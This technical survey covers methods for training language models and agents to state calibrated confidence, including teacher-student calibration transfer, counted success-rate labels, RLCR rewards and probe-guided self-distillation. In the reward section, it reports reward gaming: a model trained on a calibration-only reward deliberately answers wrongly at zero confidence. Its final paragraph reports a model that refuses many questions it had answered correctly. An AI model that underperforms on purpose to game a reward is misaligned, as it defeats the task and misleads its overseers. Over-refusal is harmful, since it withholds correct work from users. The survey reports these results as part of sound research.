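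To recalibrate the scorer for a target model, Park and colleagues had that model write eight solutions to each of 500 training problems, then continue each one eight times from every step. They fine-tuned the scorer to predict the fraction of correct continuations. The new version estimates the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the likely success rate. For the 10th percentile, the training loss penalizes overestimates nine times as heavily as underestimates.

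With this cautious estimate, Llama-3.2-1B made an average of 41 attempts per MATH500 question and Qwen2.5-Math-7B made 15. Llama's accuracy, based on the attempt that the original scorer ranked highest, was 46.2%, compared with 47.6% with 64 attempts on every question and 22.8% when the original scores determined the number of attempts. The original scorer could rank attempts well enough, but its estimates of success needed data from the model that would finish the work.

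Recalibration lowered ECE only slightly for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH500, from 0.155 to 0.141. On AIME, the recalibrated scorer had learned that the models usually fail on hard problems, but its low ECEs don't show that it could tell which attempts would succeed. An estimator that always predicted a 0% chance of success would have an ECE roughly equal to the model's accuracy, which for five of the six models is about as low as the recalibrated scorer's ECE or lower.

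### The calibration-transfer gap for agents

Lin and colleagues give a formula for the calibration-transfer gap. Let R̂ be an estimator calibrated on the teacher's runs, and let Y be 1 if the student's run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The gap is

sup_c | E[Y | R̂(h) = c] − c |,

where the expectation is over the student's runs. To compute it, one collects all the points at which the estimator gives a score of c, finds how often the student goes on to succeed, and takes the largest difference over all values of c. In the 20-step example, an estimator that is right about the teacher gives 0.67 at the start while the student succeeds 23% of the time, so the gap is at least 0.43.

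Part of the gap comes from the student's lower ability. Lin and colleagues add that the student's mistakes lead it into situations that the teacher never met. We can separate the two causes with the value functions of the teacher, V_T, and the student, V_S:

R̂(h) − V_S(h) = [R̂(h) − V_T(h)] + [V_T(h) − V_S(h)].

Suppose a coding agent has damaged a file it was editing. The estimator gives an 80% chance of success, but from this point the teacher would succeed 70% of the time and the student 40%. The estimate is 40 percentage points too high for the student, with 10 points due to the unfamiliar situation and 30 to the difference in ability. Errors from unfamiliar situations can be too high or too low. The difference in ability causes an overestimate wherever the teacher is better at finishing the work, so that error doesn't cancel out over many situations.

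Developers could have the teacher continue from the student's histories and refit the estimator to the results. This would correct the error caused by unfamiliar situations, but not the error caused by the difference in ability between teacher and student. Measuring that error requires the student's own continuations. On-policy distillation already uses the student's own histories, but it changes how the student acts, and an estimator fitted to the teacher may still overestimate the student's chance of success.

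Lin and colleagues searched the literature up to July 9, 2026, and found no study that checked predictions of final success against a distilled agent's own runs. Any such test should report early and late steps separately, because in their own experiments with undistilled agents, averaging over all steps hid overconfidence late in the runs.

The closest later test is *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (September 2026), which applied a predictor of success and failure to agents left out of the predictor's training. The median difference in calibration error between two such agents was 0.018 for predictions of success and 0.039 for failure, and the larger errors were concentrated in particular agents.

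This suggests that transfer between agents doesn't always fail, but the evidence comes from one benchmark and includes no comparison of a teacher with its distilled student. A small difference between two agents also doesn't mean the error is small for either, since the predictor could be equally overconfident about both.

### Estimates from the student's own runs

Some recent distillation methods directly estimate the student's chances of success to decide what to teach it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) samples the student's continuations at several points in a solution and measures progress by the change in their success rate between points. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) returns to a point in the student's run, tries both the student's action and the teacher's, and has the student continue from each. The step gets extra weight in training only if the student fails after its own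 action and succeeds after the teacher's.

*Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) distils search agents and estimates whether the student could reach the right conclusion from its current state. For each underlying model, it samples 32 conclusions per state and fits a separate function that uses their token probabilities to predict how often they are correct.

Sampling several continuations from one point is often impossible outside a simulator, because an agent can't unsend a message and can't always recover a deleted file. The outcomes of complete runs provide labels without rewinding. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) describes training a Qwen2.5-7B agent to state its confidence at each step, with every statement scored against the final outcome of the run. On recorded runs from three simulated environments, AUROC rose from near chance to between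 0.68 and 0.85. When the agent trained while acting in ALFWorld, its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, with no loss in task success.

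## Confidence labels counted from the student's own answers

Developers can estimate a student's chances of success from its own record of right and wrong answers, without using a teacher. This record is easy to collect for short questions, because the student can answer each one many times. Developers can then train the student to state confidence that matches its record.

### From sampled answers to a label

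The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Draw K answers to each question from the student, using only the information it will have in use.
2. Group the answers that mean the same, so that "Glasgow" and "It was Glasgow" count as one answer.
3. If there is an answer key, grade each group.
4. Turn the counts into a confidence label, such as "30%" or "low confidence".
5. Train the student to write that label after its answer.

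Suppose the student is asked ten times which city hosted the 2014 Commonwealth Games. It answers York six times, Glasgow (the correct answer) three times, and Leeds once. Three different confidence labels can be derived from these counts. The last column of the table gives each label's Brier score over the ten answers.

| Label | York (6 answers) | Glasgow (3) | Leeds (1) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
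| Success rate of the question | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| Agreement rate of the answer | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.364 |
| Correctness of the answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The student learns from the success rate which questions it tends to fail. The rate is calibrated over the ten answers, but the answers "York" and "Glasgow" get the same score.

Correctness labels can teach the student to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, provided that something in its computation distinguishes them.

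The agreement rate needs no answer key, so it is useful for questions that have none. It is a good label if answers the student gives 60% of the time are right about 60% of the time. In this example it is misleading, because York, which is wrong, gets twice the confidence of Glasgow. If all ten answers had been York, its agreement rate would be 1.0 and the success rate 0.

These counts depend on the student's sampling settings. At a sampling temperature of zero, a model always outputs its most probable token, so this student would probably answer York every time, and its success rate would be 0 instead of 0.3. Developers should therefore sample with the same settings the student will have when deployed.

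### How many samples a label needs

If the true success rate is p, the share of correct answers among K independent samples has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). At p = 0.5, this is 0.18 for K = 8 and 0.09 for K = 30. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. A student with a true success rate of 0.2 gets all of eight attempts wrong 17% of the time, which produces a misleading label of 0.

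This noise is independent between questions, so it averages out during training unless the student memorizes each question.

Language models usually train with cross-entropy loss, which teaches the student the whole distribution of labels rather than their average. With a true rate of 0.3 and ten samples per question, the label is "30%" only 27% of the time and "20%" or "40%" another 43% of the time. A student that learns these labels perfectly will state different numbers for equally hard questions, unless it always writes its most probable number.

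### Success rates for kinds of questions and for single questions

The idea of training a model to state its own success rate goes back to *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022). They gave GPT-3 many types of arithmetic problems, such as adding two three-digit numbers. For each type, they graded GPT-3's answers to 100 problems and used its accuracy as the label for every problem of that type. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 problems, each with GPT-3's original answer and the label.

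A single confidence label for a whole type of question ignores differences between questions of that type. As the researchers point out, "10 × 10 = 100" might get a low confidence label because GPT-3 fails at most multiplications of two-digit numbers. Sampling several answers to each question removes this problem.

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, sampled ten answers from the model to each question in the GSM8K training set. Their confidence label is the share of those answers that matched the key, though they call it self-consistency. They computed the loss only on the confidence statement, not on the reasoning or the answer. On new GSM8K problems, Llama-3.2-3B's ECE fell from 0.207 to 0.057, and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.81.

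A student trained on randomly assigned labels had an ECE of about 0.11, which is 0.05 higher than with the correct labels but still half of what it was before training. So roughly two thirds of the improvement in ECE did not require labels that matched the questions. Perhaps the random labels just made the student less confident overall. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the student learned which problems it tends to fail.

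### Uncertainty Distillation

In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) use an answer key to turn agreement rates into probabilities. They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-8B with the multiple-choice datasets MMLU and SocialIQA, the latter of which covers everyday social situations.

For each dataset, the researchers took 20,000 questions and sampled 100 answers to each. They extracted the chosen option, removed differences in punctuation and capitalization, and calculated the share of samples that gave each answer. Grouping more varied answers would require a more elaborate method, such as using a second model to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

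They then fitted a calibration curve that maps each agreement rate to the share of answers at that rate that are correct. They used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. If answers with an agreement rate of 0.6 are right 45% of the time, York's label becomes 0.45. The questions should be new to the student, because it may be unusually consistent and accurate on questions it has trained on. They used the same questions to fit the curve and to train the student, but a single curve fitted to so many answers can overfit only slightly.

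The final step is to divide the probabilities into five equal ranges, labeled from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and add the matching phrase to each answer. The training set contains the student's correct answers and at most one incorrect answer per question. After fine-tuning, the student gives an answer and a confidence phrase in a single response.

The table compares the trained students with the same models before training, given the same prompt. It also includes semantic clustering, which samples 20 answers at the time of use and measures how much their meanings vary.

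| Model and dataset | AUROC, before training | AUROC, semantic clustering | AUROC, after training | Accuracy, before training | Accuracy, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B, MMLU | 0.587 | 0.667 | 0.693 | 63.7% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 0.548 | 0.646 | 0.743 | 61.3% | 53.2% |
| Ministral-8B, SocialIQA | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.632 | 72.1% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SocialIQA | 0.545 | 0.601 | 0.784 | 68.5% | 65.3% |

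The trained students ranked their answers better in all four cases, and answers in the top two confidence ranges were right 76% to 83% of the time. Hager and colleagues also sorted the semantic clustering scores into five ranges, which may have lowered that method's AUROC. They report no ECE because the phrases have no exact numerical values.

They also conclude that accuracy did not drop notably, but Llama's MMLU score fell by eight points. The incorrect answers in the training set may partly explain this drop. In a test with a smaller model, Instruct-T5, raising the number of incorrect answers per question from zero to three increased AUROC from 0.723 to 0.757 and lowered accuracy from 52.9% to 44.7%.

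For Llama on SocialIQA, the calibration curve raised AUROC from 0.680 to 0.784. A curve that never falls can't reverse the order of two labels, but it can raise AUROC by changing which of the five phrases each answer gets. If most raw agreement rates are above 0.8, most answers share one phrase without the curve, and the curve can spread them over several.

The curve did not help FLAN-T5, which had already trained on the calibration questions. AUROC was 0.873 with the curve and 0.883 without it, and the model's calibrated token probabilities did better than either (0.892).

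Sampling takes most of the compute. For SocialIQA, it took about 350 GPU-hours, whereas fine-tuning either model took three hours on two GPUs.

### Why one answer per question can be enough

Counting is optional if the loss is the squared error. Let Y be 1 if the student's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, let μ be the student's success rate, and let q be its stated confidence. The expected squared error is

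E[(q − Y)²] = μ(1 − q)² + (1 − μ)q² = (q − μ)² + μ(1 − μ).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the error is lowest when q = μ. For a success rate of 0.3, the expected error is 0.21 at q = 0.3, 0.30 at q = 0.6 and 0.70 at q = 1.

Training on a single answer also moves the student's confidence in the right direction on average. The derivative of (q − Y)² with respect to q is 2(q − Y), which averages to 2(q − μ), the same as if the label were the exact success rate. Individual steps are noisier, but the noise averages out over many questions. When sampling is the main constraint and graded questions are plentiful, answering 2,000 questions once is better than answering 200 questions ten times, because the student sees more kinds of questions. When graded questions are scarce, repeated sampling gets more information out of each one.

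Single outcomes have another advantage over success rates when the confidence can depend on the answer as well as the question. The error is then lowest when q equals the chance that this particular answer is right, so the student can learn to give Glasgow more confidence than York.

Some other losses lack this property. With single outcomes, cross-entropy on the confidence statement teaches the student to write only "0%" and "100%", as CaOPD does when K = 1. The absolute error |q − Y| is worse. Its expected value is μ + q(1 − 2μ), which is lowest at q = 0 when μ is below 0.5 and at q = 1 when μ is above 0.5. A student trained on this loss would therefore learn to state only 0% or 100% confidence.

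### ConfTuner

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the squared error to a model that states its confidence in words. After the student has answered, it computes a probability for each possible confidence from 0% to 100%. If pᵢ is the probability of writing i%, the loss is

Σ pᵢ (Y − i/100)².

This loss is the expected squared error of the number the student is about to write. It is lowest when the student gives all its probability to the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. Because the loss is a smooth function of the probabilities, ordinary fine-tuning can minimize it without reinforcement learning.

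The training set had one answer to each of 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining several facts. Training took four minutes on four GPUs. By comparison, an earlier method, SaySelf, used 100 samples for each of 90,000 questions. The table gives ECE before and after training, on HotpotQA and on average over four other datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other datasets, before | Other datasets, after |
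|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |

Single outcomes were clearly enough for Llama. Qwen stayed badly miscalibrated even on the dataset it was trained on, which shows that training doesn't always reach a loss's minimum, even when that minimum is the right one. Average AUROC across the five datasets rose for every model, and Llama's rose from 0.592 to 0.674.

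The trained models were less accurate than the originals in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, mostly by one to three points. The largest loss was 5.7 points, for Ministral on StrategyQA. Li and colleagues describe the trained models' accuracy as comparable to the originals'.

### A reward for being right and for knowing it

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the squared error in reinforcement learning. Their method, RLCR, gives each response the reward

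R = Y − (q − Y)².

At confidence 0.8, a correct answer earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96 and an incorrect one earns −0.64. If the student states its true chance of success μ, its expected reward is μ − μ(1 − μ) = μ². This rises with μ, so the student does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that likelihood accurately.

Both terms are necessary. If the reward is only −(q − Y)², the student can get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. When the researchers trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero.

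A logarithmic penalty is also lowest when the stated confidence equals the true success rate, but it can outweigh the reward for a correct answer. At a success rate of μ = 0.2, an honest answer has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. In a guessing game that depends heavily on chance, a model trained with the logarithmic penalty stopped making valid guesses. On HotpotQA, the model trained with this penalty did not collapse, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

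Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA questions, removing some of the relevant paragraphs so that many questions were hard to answer. They trained another copy on mathematics. The classifier in the table is a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained on single outcomes to predict whether the student was right.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Mathematics accuracy | Mathematics ECE |
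|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Same student, with a classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 72.9% | 0.10 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 72.7% | 0.10 |

RLCR removed most of the miscalibration with almost no loss of accuracy, but it improved the ranking of answers less. On HotpotQA, RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.235 for a constant confidence equal to its accuracy. In mathematics, the classifier ranked the answers better than RLCR did, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. A short round of fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's analyses of the student's solutions, done before RLCR, closed this gap.

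### What such rewards cost in accuracy

Other researchers have found larger losses, as in Zhang and colleagues' comparison of RLCR with GRPO. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with both methods. Accuracy on AIME 2024 was 40.0% with GRPO and 32.8% with RLCR. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, it was 32.0% with GRPO and 26.7% with RLCR.

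The loss on AIME is larger than the average loss, but AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. On MATH-500 and two sets of problems from the easier AMC contests, RLCR was more accurate than the GRPO model that also had to state its confidence. Across all five mathematics sets, RLCR averaged 56.5% and that GRPO model averaged 57.4%. A GRPO model evaluated through its token probabilities instead of a stated confidence averaged 60.4%, so much of the loss may come from having to state a confidence.

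Ma and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between training for accuracy and training for calibration. In an overconfident model, more confident responses also tend to be correct more often, so training for accuracy raises confidence. Training for calibration lowers confidence and may also discourage good responses. But their proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as fixed, whereas RLCR's penalty depends on whether each response is right. At any confidence above 0.5, the penalty is larger for a wrong answer than for a right one, so it favours accuracy.

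RLCR's reward suggests another explanation. For a response with confidence q, the difference between being right and being wrong is

[1 − (1 − q)²] − [−q²] = 2q.

When the reward covers only correctness, a correct answer always earns 1 more than a wrong one. With RLCR, the difference is 1.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and only 0.2 at a confidence of 0.1. A student that has learned to state low confidence on hard problems therefore gains little reward from solving one. This fits the results, which show losses on AIME but none on MATH-500. However, GRPO normally rescales the rewards within each group of responses to a question, which can undo the effect, so this is at most part of the explanation.

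As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose separately rewarding the reasoning and answer tokens for correctness and the confidence statement tokens for calibration. Averaged over the five mathematics sets, accuracy was 60.8% and ECE was 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. When they applied a combined reward to the whole response instead, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

Ma and colleagues use a calibration target that mixes the correctness of each response with the success rate of the eight responses sampled for the same question, which GRPO has to generate anyway. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) also uses a group success rate as its target. When Ma and colleagues tested the two targets separately, success rates gave the lower ECE on MATH-500 (0.038, against 0.068 with single outcomes), but single outcomes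 gave the lower ECE on AIME 2025 (0.141, against 0.433 with success rates). Signs of a mistake in the answer itself may carry over to harder problems better than a sense of which questions are difficult.

This comparison puts single outcomes at a disadvantage because the reward uses the absolute error, which, as shown above, pushes a student trained on them towards a confidence of 0 or 1. Using the squared error would make the comparison fairer.

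More recent papers change the reward further. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning, to try to improve calibration without losing much accuracy. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds rewards tied to chosen levels of acceptable risk, and reports that with these rewards, removing the squared-error term has little effect or even helps.

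### Repeated errors, bad grades and lucky guesses

A student that has learned a misconception will repeat it in sample after sample. Drawing more samples measures its high agreement rate more precisely but doesn't reveal the error. The calibration curve in Uncertainty Distillation corrects the resulting overconfidence on average, but not for each question. If unanimous answers are right 85% of the time, every unanimous answer is labeled 0.85, including the wrong ones. Graded labels avoid this problem in training, although the student may still be unable to recognize a misconception on a new question.

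Graded labels depend on the grader. If a grader rejects a share a of the right answers and accepts a share b of the wrong ones, the measured success rate approaches

μ(1 − a) + (1 − μ)b,

however many answers one samples. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, a true rate of 0.90 becomes 0.815, and a true rate of 0.05 becomes 0.0925. The student learns to predict the grader's verdict. A test that uses the same grader will then report good calibration, so only a check against more careful grading can reveal the error.

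Simple graders often make such mistakes. A grader that requires an exact match with the key may reject "Glasgow, Scotland" when the key has "Glasgow". Damani and colleagues found that grading errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the HotpotQA answers, which handles differences in wording but can introduce its own errors. Agreement rates have a similar weakness, because two wordings of the same answer both score lower if they aren't grouped together.

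Lucky guesses raise the success rate. A student that guesses at random among four options still has a success rate of 0.25. That is the right confidence for this format, but the student's chance of answering the same question correctly without options may be close to zero. Guesses can also produce correct answers with faulty reasoning, and Uncertainty Distillation can include those answers in the training set as good examples.

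Under a reward for correctness alone, guessing among four options earns 0.25 on average and declining to answer earns nothing, so the student learns to guess. RLCR still allows guessing but penalizes false confidence. On average, a guess earns 0.0625 if the student states a confidence of 0.25, and −0.5 if it states a confidence of 1.

### New kinds of questions

Labels from one kind of question may teach the student a level of confidence that is wrong for another. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy across problem types was 21%. They tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, where its median accuracy was 65%. The model was underconfident on these questions, though its Brier score of 0.220 was much better than the 0.341 from always giving the single confidence level that scored best in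 training. On multiplication and division, it did no better than that constant (0.155 against 0.153).

RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA but averaged 0.21 on six other datasets, still much better than the 0.46 of the model trained only for correctness. The choice of training questions also matters. When Li and colleagues trained Llama on GSM8K instead of HotpotQA, its ECE fell from 0.128 to 0.075 on GSM8K but rose from 0.041 to 0.231 on HotpotQA.

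Good calibration on a single new dataset can be a coincidence. In Damani and colleagues' tests, the model trained only for correctness output confidences of 85% to 100% on everything. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because its accuracy there happened to be about 90%.

### Labels that go stale

A counted label describes the student as it was when it produced the samples, but training on the labels changes the student. If its success rate on a question rises from 0.3 to 0.7 while it learns to state a confidence of 0.3, it ends up underconfident by 0.4.

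Uncertainty Distillation is exposed to this problem because it trains on answers as well as confidence. In the Commonwealth Games example, the training set would include Glasgow with a low confidence. Training on that response makes the student more likely to answer Glasgow, but the label still reflects how rarely the student gave that answer before training. Incorrect answers in the training set have the opposite effect. Instruct-T5's final accuracy ranged from 44.7% to 52.9% depending on how many incorrect answers the set contained, although the labels came from the same original samples.

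Leaving the answers out of the loss doesn't fully prevent them from changing, because the answers and the confidence depend on the same weights. Jang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B only on its confidence statement, yet its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3% on GSM8K and from 41.2% to 56.6% on MATH-500. Its responses also became longer and included more self-checking. Lin, Hilton and Evans avoided the issue by scoring the trained model's confidence against the original model's answers. This cleanly tests whether a model can learn the labels, but users would receive the new model's answers.

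Reinforcement learning keeps the labels current because each update uses fresh answers from the student. Damani and colleagues suggest that adjusting to a changing success rate may also help the confidence carry over to new tasks. CaOPD likewise recomputes its success rates during training. When Ma and colleagues replaced fresh responses with responses the current model hadn't generated, average ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223 and accuracy fell from 60.8% to 56.3%. Stale labels may explain part of the decline, but the replacement also affected how the model learned to reason.

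Developers who use fixed labels can sample the student's answers again after training and compare the new success rates with its stated confidence. Rescaling the confidence scores may be enough if they are too high or too low overall, but a student that has improved on some questions and got worse on others needs new labels. The new labels can also come from a probe on the student's hidden states, which can work better than using success rates.

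## Confidence labels read from the student's hidden states

A label can accurately describe a student's results and still be hard for the student to learn, as in the earlier example of the capitals, where nothing in the student's computation distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. A probe is unlikely to produce such labels because it scores answers using only the student's hidden states. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Xi, Zhang and colleagues trained a student to state a probe's scores, a method they call probe-guided self-distillation.

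### From probe scores to training text

The main experiments used Qwen3-14B, which reasons step by step and then writes an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100. Xi and colleagues sampled its responses to 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and a larger Qwen model graded them against the answer key. They then fitted a linear probe to the grades. The probe reads the hidden state h at the last token before the answer, after the reasoning has ended, and computes

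p = σ(w·h + b),

where w and b are fitted weights and the logistic function σ turns the result into a probability.

The probe was far better calibrated than the verbalized confidence, even on three sets of factual questions that played no part in fitting it.

| Questions | Model's accuracy | ECE, verbalized confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
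| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

Only someone with access to the hidden states can use the probe directly. The researchers therefore used it to label training text for a student that states its confidence without a probe:

1. Sample 20 responses from the original model to each of 15,000 TriviaQA training questions.
2. Score each response with the probe.
3. Overwrite the stated confidence with this score, both at the end of the response and wherever it appears in the reasoning.
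4. Keep one response per question whose wording fits the new number.
5. Fine-tune the base model, the version of Qwen3-14B from before its instruction and reasoning training, on 10,000 of these responses.

One question was which British city was the first European City of Culture, in 1990. The model answered York with a confidence of 85, but the correct answer is Glasgow. The probe's score was 0.665, so "85" became "66" in both places and the answer stayed York. The new label is still high for a wrong answer.

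Step 4 removes responses that would teach the student to contradict itself, such as reasoning that includes "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, rated how well the tone of each response matched its new number, and only responses with the top rating entered the training set. The rating doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, but the filter can still change the mix of questions. With Ministral-3-8B, the second model in the study, only about 19% of responses with a probe score below 0.2 passed, partly because the model often gave several conflicting numbers when it was unsure.

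### How well the student was calibrated

The table compares the students with the original Qwen3-14B. "Other sets" means the average over EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA.

| Source of the confidence | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets | Brier score, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Original model, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.013 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
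| Student, confidence not overwritten | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.446 |
| Student, agreement rates | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| Student, success rates | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Student, probe scores | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
| Student, probe scores averaged per question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |

Fine-tuning without new labels barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) on the other sets, so the labels account for nearly all of the improvement. Rescaling the original confidence worked well on TriviaQA but not on the other sets, because the model is right far less often on them.

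A constant confidence equal to the student's accuracy on each set would have an average Brier score of about 0.175. The students trained on probe scores did better than this constant, and the students trained on success rates or agreement rates did worse. On SimpleQA, however, even the student trained on probe scores did worse than the constant, with a Brier score of 0.105 compared with 0.070. The student also didn't fully match its probe, which had an ECE of 0.062 on the other sets.

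Averaging the probe's scores over all 20 responses to a question improved the labels, even though it gave right and wrong answers to that question the same score. The probe was already poor at distinguishing between them. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.948 over all responses but 0.743 among responses to the same question. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 responses gave an accuracy of 77.8%, hardly better than the 77.1% from a majority vote.

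### Less accurate labels, better student

Xi and colleagues also measured how close each kind of label came to the original model's true success rate on the training questions. They computed labels from ten responses per question, compared them with the results of ten other responses, and corrected for sampling noise. They repeated the whole experiment on multiple-choice questions, training on MMLU and testing on both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options.

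| Labels | TriviaQA, label error | Student's ECE | Student's ECE, other sets | MMLU, label error | Student's ECE | Student's ECE, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 0.077 | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.066 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Probe scores | 0.187 | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.255 | 0.023 | 0.058 |

The label error is a root mean square, so large misses count heavily. In both experiments the success rates were much more accurate labels, but the student trained on them was much worse calibrated.

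The researchers' explanation is that a student can learn only what its own hidden state encodes. Success rates also vary for reasons the state doesn't reflect, and the student can only memorize that variation question by question.

Suppose a model always correctly names the birthplaces of 40 out of 100 minor composers and never those of the other 60, and nothing in its hidden state shows which 40. Its success rates, 1 for the 40 and 0 for the rest, are perfect labels. The probe gives every composer 0.4, for a label error of 0.49. A student trained on the probe's scores outputs 40% for any new composer and is calibrated. A student trained on the success rates with cross-entropy learns to output "100%" with probability 0.4 and "0%" otherwise, regardless of the composer, so its ECE on new composers is 0.48.

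Two hybrid label sets tested whether the ranking or the values of the probe's scores matter. One ranked the questions by success rate but took its values from the probe, so the question with the highest success rate got the highest probe score, and so on. The other kept the probe's ranking but took its values from the success rates.

| Ranking | Values | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | Correlation between student's confidence and its training labels |
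|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | Success rates | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.858 |
| Success rates | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.872 |
| Probe | Success rates | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.903 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.920 |

The probe's values are less extreme, and using them alone helped only on TriviaQA. Using the probe's ranking alone closed about 70% of the gap on the other datasets. Measured by Brier score, 92% of this gain came from questions that the students almost never answered correctly. On those questions, average confidence was 0.29 for the student trained on success rates and 0.18 for the student with the probe's ranking.

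These results are good evidence that the ranking matters, at least for Qwen, the only model in the hybrid experiments, but weaker evidence for the explanation. The correlations in the last column support it, since students reproduced probe-ranked labels more closely even on questions from training. But the student trained on success rates didn't memorize its labels. On 104 training questions with success rates near zero, its confidence differed from the label by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.14 for students whose labels used the probe's ranking. The student also started from the base model, while the probe used the hidden states of the fully trained model, so the explanation holds only if the two models represent questions similarly. Xi and colleagues say that the experiment fits their account but doesn't prove it.

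The second row of the table may also understate how well the probe's values can work. More than half of the questions (57.5%) had a success rate of at least 0.95, and the researchers broke ties at random. Only 41.6% of the questions had an average probe score that high, so more than a quarter of the questions that the model nearly always got right received a lower label, largely by chance.

### Whether the loss is part of the cause

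In the composer example, the student's ECE is high because training with cross-entropy makes it reproduce the spread of the labels. The MMLU results show this spread. On questions where the student's answer changed with the order of the options, the student trained on success rates had an average confidence of 0.51 and an accuracy of 44%. The student trained on probe scores had an average confidence of 0.62 and an accuracy of 45%, so its average was further off, but it had the lower Brier score at every level of accuracy. The confidence of the student trained on success rates varied more than twice as much between responses to the same prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.198 against 0.088.

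ConfTuner avoids this by using the squared error. It trains on single outcomes, which are even noisier than success rates, but on the other sets it had a better AUROC and Brier score than the student trained on probe scores. ConfTuner started from the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B. When Xi and colleagues also started their student from that model, the student's ECE on the other sets was 0.135, compared with ConfTuner's 0.125, and its AUROC and Brier score were also worse.

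Unpredictable variation in the labels therefore needn't ruin calibration if training averages it out. A probe averages it out before the student sees the labels. Training on success rates with squared error, and changing nothing else, would show how much of the probe's advantage remains. ConfTuner's result comes from a single run, and its stated confidences are less consistent. Among responses that also stated a confidence within the reasoning, the final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the student trained on probe scores.

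### Mistakes that hidden states don't reveal

The original model gave the same wrong answer to some MMLU questions in all four orders of the options. Only about 4% of its responses to these questions were right, but the probe's average score was 0.67 and the model's verbalized confidence was 0.89. On similar questions, students trained on probe labels had an average confidence of 0.69, and those trained on success-rate labels had 0.65, so accurate labels didn't teach the students to recognize these mistakes.

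In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) offer the explanation that a model recalls some false associations in much the same way as facts. For example, it may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often occur together. To find such errors, the researchers blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They counted an error as driven by association if this changed the output more than it did, on average, for correct answers.

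With Llama-3-8B, a probe at the last token distinguished correct answers from association errors with an AUROC of only 0.69, compared with 0.93 for other errors. Association errors made up 16% of all errors and about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects.

Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse either 1,000 association errors or 1,000 other errors, while keeping 1,000 correct answers in each case. When tested on new errors of the kind it was trained on, the model trained on other errors refused 82%, while the model trained on association errors refused only 33%. This independently supports the learnability account, because the labels were equally accurate in both cases and the student learned well only where its hidden states differed between errors and correct answers. However, the model that refused 82% of errors also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly.

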